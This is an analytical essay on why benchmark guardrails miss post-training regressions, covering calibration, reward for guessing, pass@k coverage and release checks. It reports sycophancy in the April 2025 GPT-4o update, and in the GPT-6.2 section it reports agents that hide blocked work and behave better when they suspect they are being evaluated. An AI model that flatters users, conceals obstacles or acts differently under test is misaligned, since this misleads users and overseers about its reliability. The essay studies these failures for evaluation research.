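When a benchmark measures the wrong thing, the error often cancels out in a comparison of scores from before and after training. An impossible SWE-bench task fails both times, so it only reduces the number of useful tasks. The comparison can mislead when training changes how much the defect affects the score. For example, wordier answers can lower a model's F1 score even if they are still correct, and the developer may then make an unnecessary repair. Defects can also hide damage, since code quality can decline without lowering a SWE-bench score. Before relying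 on a guardrail, a developer should therefore read some of the answers that changed from right to wrong, and some that stayed right.

Saturation is mostly a problem for ranking models. A benchmark used as a guardrail remains useful as scores saturate, until the model answers nearly every question correctly, but harder tests are also needed to detect losses in harder skills.

The effect of a leak depends on when it happened. If the answers were in the pretraining data, both versions of the model have seen them. The guardrail becomes less sensitive but still works. For example, if the model solves a fifth of the tasks from memory, a ten-point fall on the others lowers the total score by eight points. The leak distorts rankings more, because rival models may have memorised different amounts. If the answers are in the new post-training data, only the later version has seen them, and its score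 can rise while the skill gets worse. This is a realistic danger, since the Tülu 3 team found test questions in its training data. Bean and colleagues add that a popular benchmark can become less informative even without a leak, because researchers keep whichever methods happen to suit it.

Narrow coverage is the most serious of these problems for a guardrail on a general assistant. A customer who wants a model only for coding can rank the candidates on coding tests alone, but a developer has to protect performance on advice, editing and many other uses. Adding another test with exact answers helps little if it mostly measures the same general ability as the existing tests.

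A developer can address this by having people compare the two versions' answers to a sample of real requests, but this takes a lot of ratings. With 400 requests, the margin of error on a win rate is about five points. If a quarter of the requests concern writing, the margin for writing alone is about ten points. Reducing that to two points would take about 2,400 comparisons on writing, and as many again for every other use the developer wanted to protect.

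## GPT-4: exam scores kept, calibration lost

Even when a benchmark covers the right subject, post-training can greatly change a model's confidence in its answers without changing its score, because most tests record only whether each answer is right.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the base model with the RLHF model on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams, including the LSAT, many Advanced Placement (AP) tests and three sommelier tests. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that post-training had not substantially changed the model's ability.

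Individual exam scores moved more than the average. RLHF lowered 15 of them and raised 13. AP Microeconomics fell from 90.0% to 76.7%, and AP Chemistry rose from 58.3% to 71.7%. But most of the exams have fewer than 100 questions, and the fall in microeconomics is a difference of only four answers, so much of this movement is probably noise. The average also gives a 25-question mathematics contest as much weight as a 1,080-question medical test, on which the score fell from 77.9% to 74.7%. Weighting every question equally turns the small average gain into a fall of about 0.2 points, so OpenAI's conclusion holds either way.

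OpenAI also compared the two models' confidence with their accuracy on a subset of MMLU. The base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, but after RLHF the expected calibration error, which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 0.007 to 0.074. TruthfulQA scores improved with RLHF, as they had for InstructGPT, so a developer who checked only the exams and TruthfulQA would have missed the loss of calibration.

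### Measuring calibration

A model is well calibrated if about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right, and likewise at other levels. For a multiple-choice question, its confidence is usually the probability it assigns to the option it picks. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), an evaluator sorts the answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

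ECE = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |accuracy of group − average confidence of group|

Suppose a model answers ten questions before and after post-training and picks the same options both times.

| Group | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surer | 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Less sure | 5 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.75 |

Before post-training, both gaps are zero, and so is the ECE. Afterwards, the ECE is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.25. Accuracy is 60% both times. Suppose a company has staff check every answer with confidence below 0.7. Before post-training, they would check five answers and catch three of the four mistakes. Afterwards, they would check none and miss all four mistakes.

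A model that gave all ten answers a confidence of 0.6 and got six right would have a perfect ECE of zero, but its confidence would not help anyone find the mistakes. ECE also depends on how the evaluator groups the answers, so figures from different papers are hard to compare.

GPT-4's error of 0.074 can't be compared directly with the 0.25 in the example, because OpenAI's plot covers the probabilities of all four options, including those the model did not pick. Suppose a model puts all its probability on one option and is right 85% of the time. Its confidence in that option is 15 points too high. Each of the other three is right 5% of the time, so its confidence in those is 5 points too low. Averaged over all four, the error is only 0.075. GPT-4 may therefore have been considerably overconfident in the answers it picked, although other patterns could produce the same figure.

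OpenAI's two comparisons used different questions and procedures. On the exams, the model wrote an explanation before choosing an answer, while the calibration plot uses the probabilities it gave to the letters A to D. A cleaner example is Vicuna 33B, a version of Meta's first Llama model fine-tuned on chatbot conversations. On MMLU, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 57.8% to 58.6% and average confidence from 58.0% to 76.3%.

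### Why accuracy misses the change

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test depends only on which option has the highest probability. If a model gives four options 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and training cubes these numbers and rescales them to add up to 1, they become 0.64, 0.27, 0.08 and 0.01. The model picks the same option as before, but its confidence in that option rises from 0.4 to 0.64. If training did this to every question, no accuracy test of any length could detect the change.

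A KL penalty would count the change as a divergence of about 0.18 nats. But at InstructGPT's β of 0.02, this would lower the reward by less than 0.004 units, and only if the reinforcement learning prompts included such questions.

### Where the overconfidence comes from

Pretraining favours probabilities that match how often each answer is right. The pretraining loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that came next. Suppose that, among questions that look alike to the model, A is the right answer 60% of the time and B is right the other 40%. A model that gives A a probability of 0.6 has an average loss of 0.67. If it gave A a probability of 0.9, its average loss would rise to 0.98, because the loss is much higher when B is right.

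A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one works differently. If the model answers A with probability q, its expected reward is:

0.6 × q + 0.4 × (1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2 × q

This is highest at q = 1, so reinforcement learning pushes the model towards always answering A. That gets the most answers right, but it removes the information that A is right only 60% of the time. A KL penalty slows this shift but does not reverse it.

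A learned reward model adds another source of error. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that reward models favour answers with a high stated confidence, whatever their quality. They may have learned this from human raters, who, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones.

Reinforcement learning can't be the only cause, because Vicuna's developers used only supervised fine-tuning. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) describes poor calibration after preference training as a universal problem across models.

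### Restoring calibration

One remedy is to ask the model to state its confidence and subtract from its reward the squared difference between that number and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.24 for stating 0.6 and 0.40 for stating 1. The model therefore does best by stating its confidence honestly, even while the rest of the reward pushes it to give its most likely answer.

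*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* instead corrects the reward model by adding stated confidence scores to its training data. For Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, this lowered ECE by 6.44 points and raised accuracy by 2.73, so calibration can improve without reducing accuracy. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) used reinforcement learning to train Llama 2 7B to express its confidence when writing longer texts. The resulting model had a lower ECE than GPT-4 without special prompting.

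A developer can also leave the model unchanged and correct its confidence afterwards, using a formula fitted to questions with known answers. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) did this for several models and brought the average ECE below 5% on most benchmarks. But on MMLU, GPT-4o Mini reported a confidence of exactly 1.0 for 45.7% of questions, and GPT-4o did so for 22.7%. The formula can lower a model's 1.0 scores only to one shared value, so the corrected scores don't show which of those answers are wrong.

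### Tests that reward a guess

A model's ability to tell when it is likely to be wrong helps users only if the model acts on it, for example by declining to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most benchmarks teach models to answer anyway. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

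A well-calibrated base model would also make such mistakes. If it hasn't learned somebody's birthday, it spreads its probability across many possible dates, and a date sampled from them is almost certain to be wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a calibrated base model should get roughly 20% or more of birthday questions wrong. Post-training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in such cases, but accuracy scoring gives no credit for that answer, while a guess always has some chance of being right.

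Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions. On the other 40, one model declines to answer and the other guesses, with a 10% chance of being right on each.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy | Score if a wrong answer costs one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60% | 60 |
| Bold | 64 | 36 | 0 | 64% | 28 |

With a guardrail on accuracy, a developer who taught the bold model to be cautious would see accuracy fall four points and might discard the improvement. This is a worse failure than in the calibration example, where measuring accuracy only missed the damage.

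Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The Tülu 3 team used five of those nine, in some form, to develop or check its models. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers on a scale, but its instructions may favour an invented answer over an honest refusal.

Their remedy is to charge for wrong answers and state the price in the prompt. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs k and declining earns 0, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of:

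p − k × (1 − p)

This is positive when p is greater than k / (1 + k), which is the break-even confidence. To make models answer only above a chosen confidence t, the test should set k = t / (1 − t). That gives a cost of 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper prints 2 points for 75%, but by its own formula that would put the threshold at 67%.)

If the test did not disclose its penalty for wrong answers, a model could not adjust its caution to match, and a developer could reasonably dispute the choice of penalty. When the prompt states the confidence threshold, the same model can answer more readily at 50% than at 90%, and an evaluator can check whether its errors fall as the threshold rises.

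### Is scoring the main problem?

Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing is the best strategy under right-or-wrong scoring and show how common such scoring is. They don't train models with and without it to measure how much it changes the models' behaviour. The effect depends on how hard developers work to raise accuracy, and other parts of training could have a similar effect. For example, a laboratory could change the scoring of every benchmark and still use a reward model that rewards bluffing.

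Even training on style can change how often a model declines to answer. Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, trained Qwen3.8-27B on 519 examples to write short Korean answers without lists, then asked it ambiguous social questions whose correct answer was "unknown". On average, the style-trained models gave some other answer 0.82 percentage points more often than the original model, while models trained on the same prompts with the unedited answers did so 1.53 points less often. The gap is small, but the results of the three training runs of each kind did not overlap. Han also cites Kirichenko and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning for reasoning made models about 24% worse at abstaining.

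Some researchers doubt that training can eliminate hallucination. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues answer that a system would never hallucinate if it used a database of answers and a calculator and said "I don't know" to everything else. The disagreement is largely about whether declining to answer counts as a failure, since a system that declined nearly everything would be honest but not very useful.

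Guessing is also more useful in some tasks than in others. Kalai and colleagues want to add confidence thresholds to SWE-bench, but a programmer who can run the tests may want an attempt that has a 30% chance of working. A wrong date in a biography is harder to notice. The right penalty for a mistake depends on how much harm it does and how easily the user can detect it. Kalai and colleagues concede that a benchmark can't reflect all of this, but think even an arbitrary threshold would be better than none.

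"Why Language Models Hallucinate" also argues that adding a few hallucination tests won't help much while most other tests reward guessing. That is true of a leaderboard or an average. But a single test can be enough if a developer uses it as a guardrail and rejects any model that fails it, whatever the model's other scores. The developer still has to publish a lower accuracy than a competitor whose model guesses.

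### Guessing by the models of 2026

The AA-Omniscience benchmark does penalise guessing. Artificial Analysis (2025) launched it with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The company argued that models should never make up facts, although in coding, attempts that may fail can be useful. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so answering raises a model's expected score only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that only four of 40 models scored above zero.

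The benchmark also has a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

The rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in October, both at maximum reasoning effort, according to Artificial Analysis. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 11% and Gemini 4 Argon 4%, both at high effort, on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October version of the test.

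Gemini 4 Carbon's net score was 54 and Claude Opus 5.5's was 48. Together with the hallucination rates, these scores imply roughly the following results, as percentages of all questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 |

Claude has the higher accuracy but Gemini has the higher net score, much like the bold and cautious models above. Their net scores would tie if the penalty for a wrong answer were about half a point. A user who thinks mistakes should be penalized more than that should prefer Gemini for questions like these, even though Claude would rank higher on an accuracy leaderboard.

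A model can have a low hallucination rate without answering many questions correctly. In September, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate on the test, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only a billion parameters. Gemini 4 Argon's net score was below 46, the third-highest score, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. A developer who used the hallucination rate as a guardrail would also need one on accuracy, because otherwise a model that answered no questions would pass.

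The differences between companies suggest that guessing depends heavily on training choices, not only on a model's capability. Changes within one company are better evidence. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. OpenAI therefore found a way to reduce guessing while most public benchmarks still rewarded it. Artificial Analysis later reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, but it had removed some easy questions in between, so the higher figure doesn't necessarily mean that guessing increased again.

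We can't tell from these figures which choices mattered. The companies' models differ in pretraining data, size, reward and much else, and a model may also decline to answer because of instructions or filters added after training. The rate is also a rough measure of willingness to guess, since it leaves out correct guesses and covers a different set of questions for each model. To find out whether post-training caused the guessing, a company would have to run the test on the same model before and after each stage and record its confidence as well as its answers.

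## GPT-4o and GPT-5.2: good test results, worse behaviour or prose

Evaluators can check calibration and guessing against known answers, but not flattery or clumsy prose. In 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, and GPT-5.2, which wrote clumsy prose.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

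The update combined several changes, including some that made better use of user feedback, fresher data and ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals. Some measure whether an answer is correct, helpful or safe, and others whether users like it. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Thumbs ratings probably made this worse, since users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

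Changes that look harmless one at a time can have a large effect together. Suppose a model can give a frank answer or a flattering one, both equally likely at first, and the main signal gives the frank answer a reward lead of 0.30. Three changes each reduce that lead by 0.12, so together they put the flattering answer 0.06 ahead. With a KL penalty at InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the odds of a frank answer under the best policy are e^(lead/0.02) to 1.

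| Changes included | Lead of the frank answer | Flattering answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | Almost none |
| One | 0.18 | 0.01% |
| Two | 0.06 | 5% |
| All three | −0.06 | 95% |

A team that tested each change separately would see flattery about once in 8,000 answers. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but no one outside the company has tested it, because OpenAI hasn't published its real weights or results from retraining the model with one change left out.

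### Four kinds of check

OpenAI put the update through its usual checks before release.

| Check | What it involves | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Test sets for mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testing | Experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves | Some felt that it was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly tests of harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide | No failure reported |
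| A/B tests | A small group of users gets the new model, and OpenAI compares ratings, preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |

Only safety evaluations could normally block a release at OpenAI. The company also tested for hallucination and deception, but mainly to track progress over time. None of its release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for a while and the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, discourages it.

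The testers did not name the problem either, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores and happy users because a few experts had vague misgivings. It released the update and later called this "the wrong call".

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions ChatGPT receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

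### Why users' approval was weak evidence

The A/B tests compared the two versions partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had trained the model to improve. A good result was therefore weak evidence that the model had become more helpful rather than just more agreeable. Gao and colleagues' experiments on over-optimisation showed the same problem with reward models.

A larger A/B test would have measured the same thing more precisely. Someone who asks for comments on an angry resignation letter may well give a thumbs-up to praise and regret it only after sending the letter. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published that week, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

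Yet OpenAI recognised the problem within two days of the full launch, probably in part because people could now describe what was wrong and show each other examples. The A/B test had mostly reduced their reactions to totals. A developer could get some of this detail earlier by reading a sample of the conversations in which the new model received better ratings than the old one.

The checks that the model passed included OpenAI's own evaluations, some of them on personality, and trials with real users, so this episode is not proof that public benchmarks in particular are poor guardrails. Replacing SQuAD or MMLU with private tests would not have caught the fault unless one of those tests measured it. Having people compare answers to real requests helps with uses that benchmarks don't cover well, but it is also unreliable when people enjoy the fault.

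One simple, direct test of sycophancy is to show the model the same weak business plan twice, once as the user's own idea and once as a rival's, and compare its verdicts. There is no single right verdict, but a large difference between the two suggests sycophancy, and an evaluator can track that difference from one version of the model to the next.

### Blocking a launch on a feeling

OpenAI's most important promise was to let behaviour block a launch. It would consider hallucination, deception, reliability and personality in its safety review, and act on qualitative signals or rough measurements "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also promised to:

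- add sycophancy tests to its release checks and improve its other evaluations;
- give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch;
- announce even small updates and list their known limitations.

In its shorter account, OpenAI also said it would give long-term satisfaction more weight when using feedback, and would let users choose between several default personalities.

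Whether it is sensible to block a release because testers feel uneasy depends on how often they feel uneasy about updates that turn out fine, which OpenAI has not disclosed. Suppose that 5 updates in 100 have a serious fault, and that testers worry about 80% of the faulty updates and 30% of the sound ones. They would then raise concerns about 4 faulty updates and 28.5 sound ones, so only about one warning in eight would be right.

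Blocking a launch after every warning would still be worthwhile if a faulty launch did more than about seven times the harm of an unnecessary delay. It could easily do that much harm when hundreds of millions of people use the model, some of them for deeply personal advice. OpenAI could also investigate each warning before deciding. In April 2025 it might have delayed the update for a few days, asked the testers for examples of what bothered them, and run both versions on similar prompts.

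Vetoes based on qualitative testing have their own risks. The testers are OpenAI staff, whose taste may differ from users', and any change of personality can feel wrong to people used to the old one. Someone also has to be willing to overrule good test results. Unless a particular person has that authority, the decision will probably follow the scores, because they are easier to defend than testers' impressions.

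### GPT-5.2's writing

In the second case, the complaints came from users. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and presented it as its most capable series for professional work, with improvements in spreadsheets, presentations and code. At a developer town hall the following month, someone asked chief executive Sam Altman about feedback that GPT-5.2's writing was "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with GPT-4.5's. Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality* quotes Altman as replying, "I think we just screwed that up."

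Altman said OpenAI had decided to put most of its effort into intelligence, reasoning, coding and engineering. He said the company had limited bandwidth and sometimes neglected one thing while focusing on another. He still thought the decision was right, and hoped later GPT-5 models would write much better than GPT-4.5.

Altman's remarks suggest that OpenAI neglected prose because it had other priorities. They do not mention a guardrail, which would have harmed the writing in a different way. Suppose a team has two candidate models, A and B. Readers prefer B's prose, but B scores a point lower than A on a knowledge test. If the team releases A because it has a rule against any drop on that test, the guardrail has made the writing worse. If nobody worked on prose and the team never produced a model like B, the guardrail did not affect the writing.

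A third possibility is that training on reasoning and code damaged a skill the model already had. Altman's explanation doesn't rule this out. The remedy depends on the cause. Neglect calls for more work on writing, while forgetting calls for replay or a different training method. If a guardrail had caused the loss, OpenAI would have to accept a lower score somewhere else.

OpenAI published no measurement of the decline, so we can't tell how large it was or which explanation is right. We also can't learn much about the effect of post-training from the comparison with GPT-4.5, because that model belongs to a different series. OpenAI emphasised natural conversation and help with writing when it introduced GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Blind comparisons of prose from each stage of GPT-5.2's training would be more informative.

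Individual reviews can't establish whether GPT-5.2's writing got worse overall. Wilkins, in *Sam Altman Says Oops, They Accidentally Made the New Version of ChatGPT*, quotes the data scientist Mehul Gupta, who found the model's tone flatter and its translations worse. Gupta also reported that when it worked on contracts and other long documents, it forgot earlier details and contradicted itself. These complaints could help someone design tests, but they come from one reviewer, and satisfied users have less reason to write about a model. "Writing" also covers several skills. OpenAI's announcement said that technical writing had improved in GPT-5.2 Instant, the version that answers quickly, and this could be true even if its essays and emails had become harder to read.

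Hard-to-read prose should be easier to catch than flattery, because readers notice it at once. A side-by-side comparison on ordinary writing requests would probably have shown a large decline. Such requests are common in ChatGPT, so a general A/B test should have included many of them. OpenAI may have run such a test and accepted the result, or gains on other requests may have offset the decline in the average.

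### Llama 2's rhymes

Developers had seen this kind of loss before. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta trained its chat models in successive versions. For most of the process, Meta used rejection sampling, fine-tuning each new version on the answers that a reward model scored highest.

At first, each version learned only from answers written by the version just before it. The models kept improving overall, but people who read the third version's poems noticed that it was worse at rhyming than earlier versions.

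Touvron and colleagues responded by training later versions on the best answers from all earlier versions. They reported that this fixed the problem and considerably improved performance, but gave no figures. The method is a form of replay, much like the one Shen and colleagues tested.

The original method could lose a skill such as rhyming if few of the prompts asked for poems, or if the reward model gave little weight to rhyme. The winning answers would then contain fewer good rhymes than the model could have written. The next version would train on those answers and write the examples for the version after it. Once rhyming had declined, nothing in the latest batch would restore it. This mechanism is a guess, and Touvron and colleagues said that the causes of forgetting needed more research.

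The Llama 2 case is stronger evidence of forgetting than the GPT-5.2 case, because the team was comparing successive versions of the same model and the loss went away when the team brought back the old answers. But without figures, we cannot tell how much of the skill was lost or recovered. A program with a pronunciation dictionary can check whether two lines rhyme, so the team could have turned what its readers noticed into an easy-to-run guardrail for later versions.

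### GPT-6.2: reporting a fault and launching

By November 2026, OpenAI was publishing test results for some of the behaviour it had once used only to track progress. Its new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes this behaviour in a section called "Blocker Deception".

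Suppose a manager asks an agent to total the sales from four regional files, and one of them won't open. The agent adds up the other three and presents the result as the company's total. A grader who checks only the arithmetic and whether the report looks finished might give it full marks. An incomplete answer with a warning would have been more useful to the manager.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. Like the emergency change to GPT-4o's system prompt, this avoids retraining the model. But it protects only people who use the model with those instructions, so a business that builds its own agent on the API would presumably have to write and test similar ones.

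This release process worked better than GPT-4o's in one respect, because OpenAI had a test for the fault and disclosed the result at launch. Releasing the models anyway didn't break its 2025 promise to treat deception as a possible reason to block a launch. OpenAI may have judged the mitigation good enough.

*OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Astra set new highs on professional and scientific benchmarks at less than a third of its predecessor's cost per task. Yet early testers complained that the models got stuck in unproductive loops, abandoned assignments early and wrote summaries that were hard to understand. One tester spent days trying to improve a coding project, which ended up performing worse than before. Others praised Astra for spotting problems that rival models had missed.

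OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux replied that the company had made substantial changes in the three or four days before launch, and that some reviewers had probably missed them. That may well explain some of the complaints. But such late changes left little time for the hands-on testing that OpenAI had promised to value more, and the GPT-4o update had shown that separately tested changes can combine badly. After the launch, Altman said that OpenAI had more work to do on making its models "nice to work with" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*). Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews new models in detail, found that feedback on the released Astra was still mostly negative.

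The alignment scores also need careful reading. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the system card reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of knowing when it was being evaluated. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading over time, and takes similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground.

For example, suppose a model hides obstacles in 10% of tasks when it thinks they are real work, and in 2% when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test 30% of the time, the measured rate is 7.6%. If a new version suspects a test 60% of the time but otherwise behaves the same, the measured rate falls to 5.2%, although users would see no improvement. OpenAI measured more omissions in GPT-6.2 Astra despite its greater awareness of tests. If Astra does behave better when it suspects a test, the true increase is probably larger than the measured one.

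## Post-trained agents: better first attempts, fewer tasks solved over many attempts

Suppose a base model solves each of ten tasks on 10% of attempts. After post-training, it always solves five of the tasks and never solves the other five. The table gives the expected share of tasks that each version solves at least once.

| Attempts per task | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% |
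| 7 | 52% | 50% |
| 32 | 97% | 50% |

The post-trained model is the better choice when the first attempt needs to work, but the base model is better for someone who can make 32 attempts and keep whichever one succeeds. Most benchmark scores measure only first-attempt success, so they would show post-training as a large improvement.

The first row is pass@1 and the last is pass@32. In general, pass@k is the chance of solving a task at least once in k attempts, averaged over tasks. Researchers also call it coverage. If a model has made n attempts at a task and c of them succeeded, the standard estimate is:

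pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, so the fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n all fail. With one success in four attempts, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 0.5.

### Fourteen models before and after post-training

*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests for this trade-off in agents, which are models that use tools over several steps. Earlier evidence came mostly from mathematics and coding, where base models see many examples in pretraining. Tool use is much rarer in pretraining text, so one might expect post-training to add abilities there rather than narrow them.

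The team compared 14 base models, with 3 to 35 billion parameters, with the post-trained versions that their developers had released. The models came from the Gemma 4, Ministral 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5 families. Each made 128 attempts at every task in three benchmarks:

- BFCL has 200 tasks that require function calls over several turns of conversation.
- WebShop has 500 shopping instructions for a simulated store, and an attempt succeeds only if the purchase matches the instruction in full.
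- ACEBench has 770 tasks in the version used here, nearly all of them shorter tool-calling problems.

Gemma 4 31B lost the most coverage, on WebShop. The table gives the percentage of tasks with each outcome.

| Outcome over 128 attempts | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Always solved | 0.0 | 26.0 |
| Sometimes solved | 87.6 | 30.0 |
| Never solved | 12.4 | 44.0 |

Post-training raised pass@1 from about 18% to 40% but lowered pass@128 from 87.6% to 56.0%. The base model caught up after only about three attempts. It solved 165 tasks that the post-trained model never solved, while the post-trained model solved only seven that the base model never did.

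"Never" means not once in 128 attempts. A model that solves a task 1% of the time still has a 28% chance of failing all 128, so the model may still solve some of the lost tasks, but very rarely.

In the smallest model of each family, however, post-training raised coverage in 9 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The share of BFCL tasks that Ministral 3 3B solved at least once rose from 24.0% to 61.5%, partly because the base version was poor at writing valid tool calls. In the largest models, post-training lowered coverage in 11 of 12 combinations, though often only slightly.

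### What the tax measures

Oh and colleagues summarise each comparison in one number. They first calculate how much a model gains from retrying, up to a budget of K attempts:

S(K) = Σ (pass@K − pass@k) / ((K − 1) × (1 − pass@1)), summed over k from 1 to K − 1

This lies between 0 and 1, and it is high when many tasks fail on the first attempt and succeed on a late one. The sharpening tax is the difference between the two models:

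tax = S(K) of the base model − S(K) of the post-trained model

For the ten tasks above, with K = 32, the base model has an S of 0.27. The post-trained model gains nothing from retrying, so its S is zero and the tax is 0.27.

At 128 attempts, the tax was positive in 36 of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark. But a positive tax doesn't necessarily mean coverage fell. Suppose post-training had instead raised the success rate on all ten tasks from 10% to 50%. The new model would do better at any number of attempts, yet the tax would be 0.21 because the model would need fewer retries.

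Gemma 4 12B's tax on BFCL was positive even though its coverage rose from 47% to 74%. In 12 of the 36 combinations with a positive tax, the post-trained model solved more tasks over 128 attempts than the base model.

Coverage itself fell in 26 of the 42 combinations. In 18 of these, the 95% confidence interval excluded zero, so the loss is unlikely to depend on the benchmark's particular choice of tasks. Post-training clearly raised coverage in 13 combinations, and the direction of the change was unclear in the remaining 11. Lost coverage is common, especially in larger models, but less widespread than the figure of 36 suggests.

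The tax can at least be estimated from few attempts. Its value from 8 attempts on half of the tasks predicted its value from 32 attempts on the other half, with a rank correlation of 0.85. A developer who wants a guardrail on coverage could use the 8-attempt estimate as an early warning, then compare pass@k directly at the number of attempts that customers are likely to make.

### Whether the comparison is fair

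The base models have no built-in format for conversations or tool calls, so Oh and colleagues gave them a harness, a layer of software between the model and the benchmark. It describes the tools in plain text, converts the model's replies into tool calls, and stops the model if it starts generating the store's response itself. The prompt contains no examples of solved tasks. The post-trained models used each benchmark's normal set-up.

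On WebShop, the base version of Gemma 4 31B did better than the post-trained version only when it had the harness. With 32 attempts per task, the base model solved 78.4% of tasks with the harness and 38.8% without it, while the post-trained model solved 52.0% without it. The harness alone can't explain the base model's higher score, because the post-trained model reached only 54.4% with the same harness. On BFCL, the harness lowered the post-trained models' average pass@32 from 61.9% to 37.1%, so it seems fair to test them with the normal set-up.

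A more serious limitation is that the team turned off thinking mode, which lets some of the post-trained models reason at length before acting. They did this so that every attempt would use a similar amount of computation, but many people would leave thinking mode on. When the team turned it on for two large models on BFCL, the models' accuracy and coverage improved, but the base models still caught up after many attempts. This check did not include WebShop, where the largest losses occurred.

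Luck could also inflate the base models' coverage. Oh and colleagues chose benchmarks that check the result of a model's actions, so that a model could not get credit for reaching a correct final answer through flawed reasoning. But an agent can still buy the right product by chance. If each guess has a one-in-fifty chance of being right, at least one of 128 guesses will be right 92% of the time. This doubt is reasonable for models that rarely succeed, but less convincing for Gemma 4 31B, whose base version solved nearly a fifth of WebShop tasks on the first attempt.

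Finally, the developers have not fully disclosed how they trained their models, so the comparison can't show which stage of post-training reduced coverage. Supervised fine-tuning could also have reduced it, as well as reinforcement learning. In *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026), a model with a moderate amount of supervised fine-tuning solved 15.2% of problems on a mathematics test at the first attempt and 30.5% when it had several attempts. With excessive fine-tuning, the share solved at the first attempt rose to 15.8%, but the share solved over several attempts fell to 27.0%.

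### Who needs many attempts

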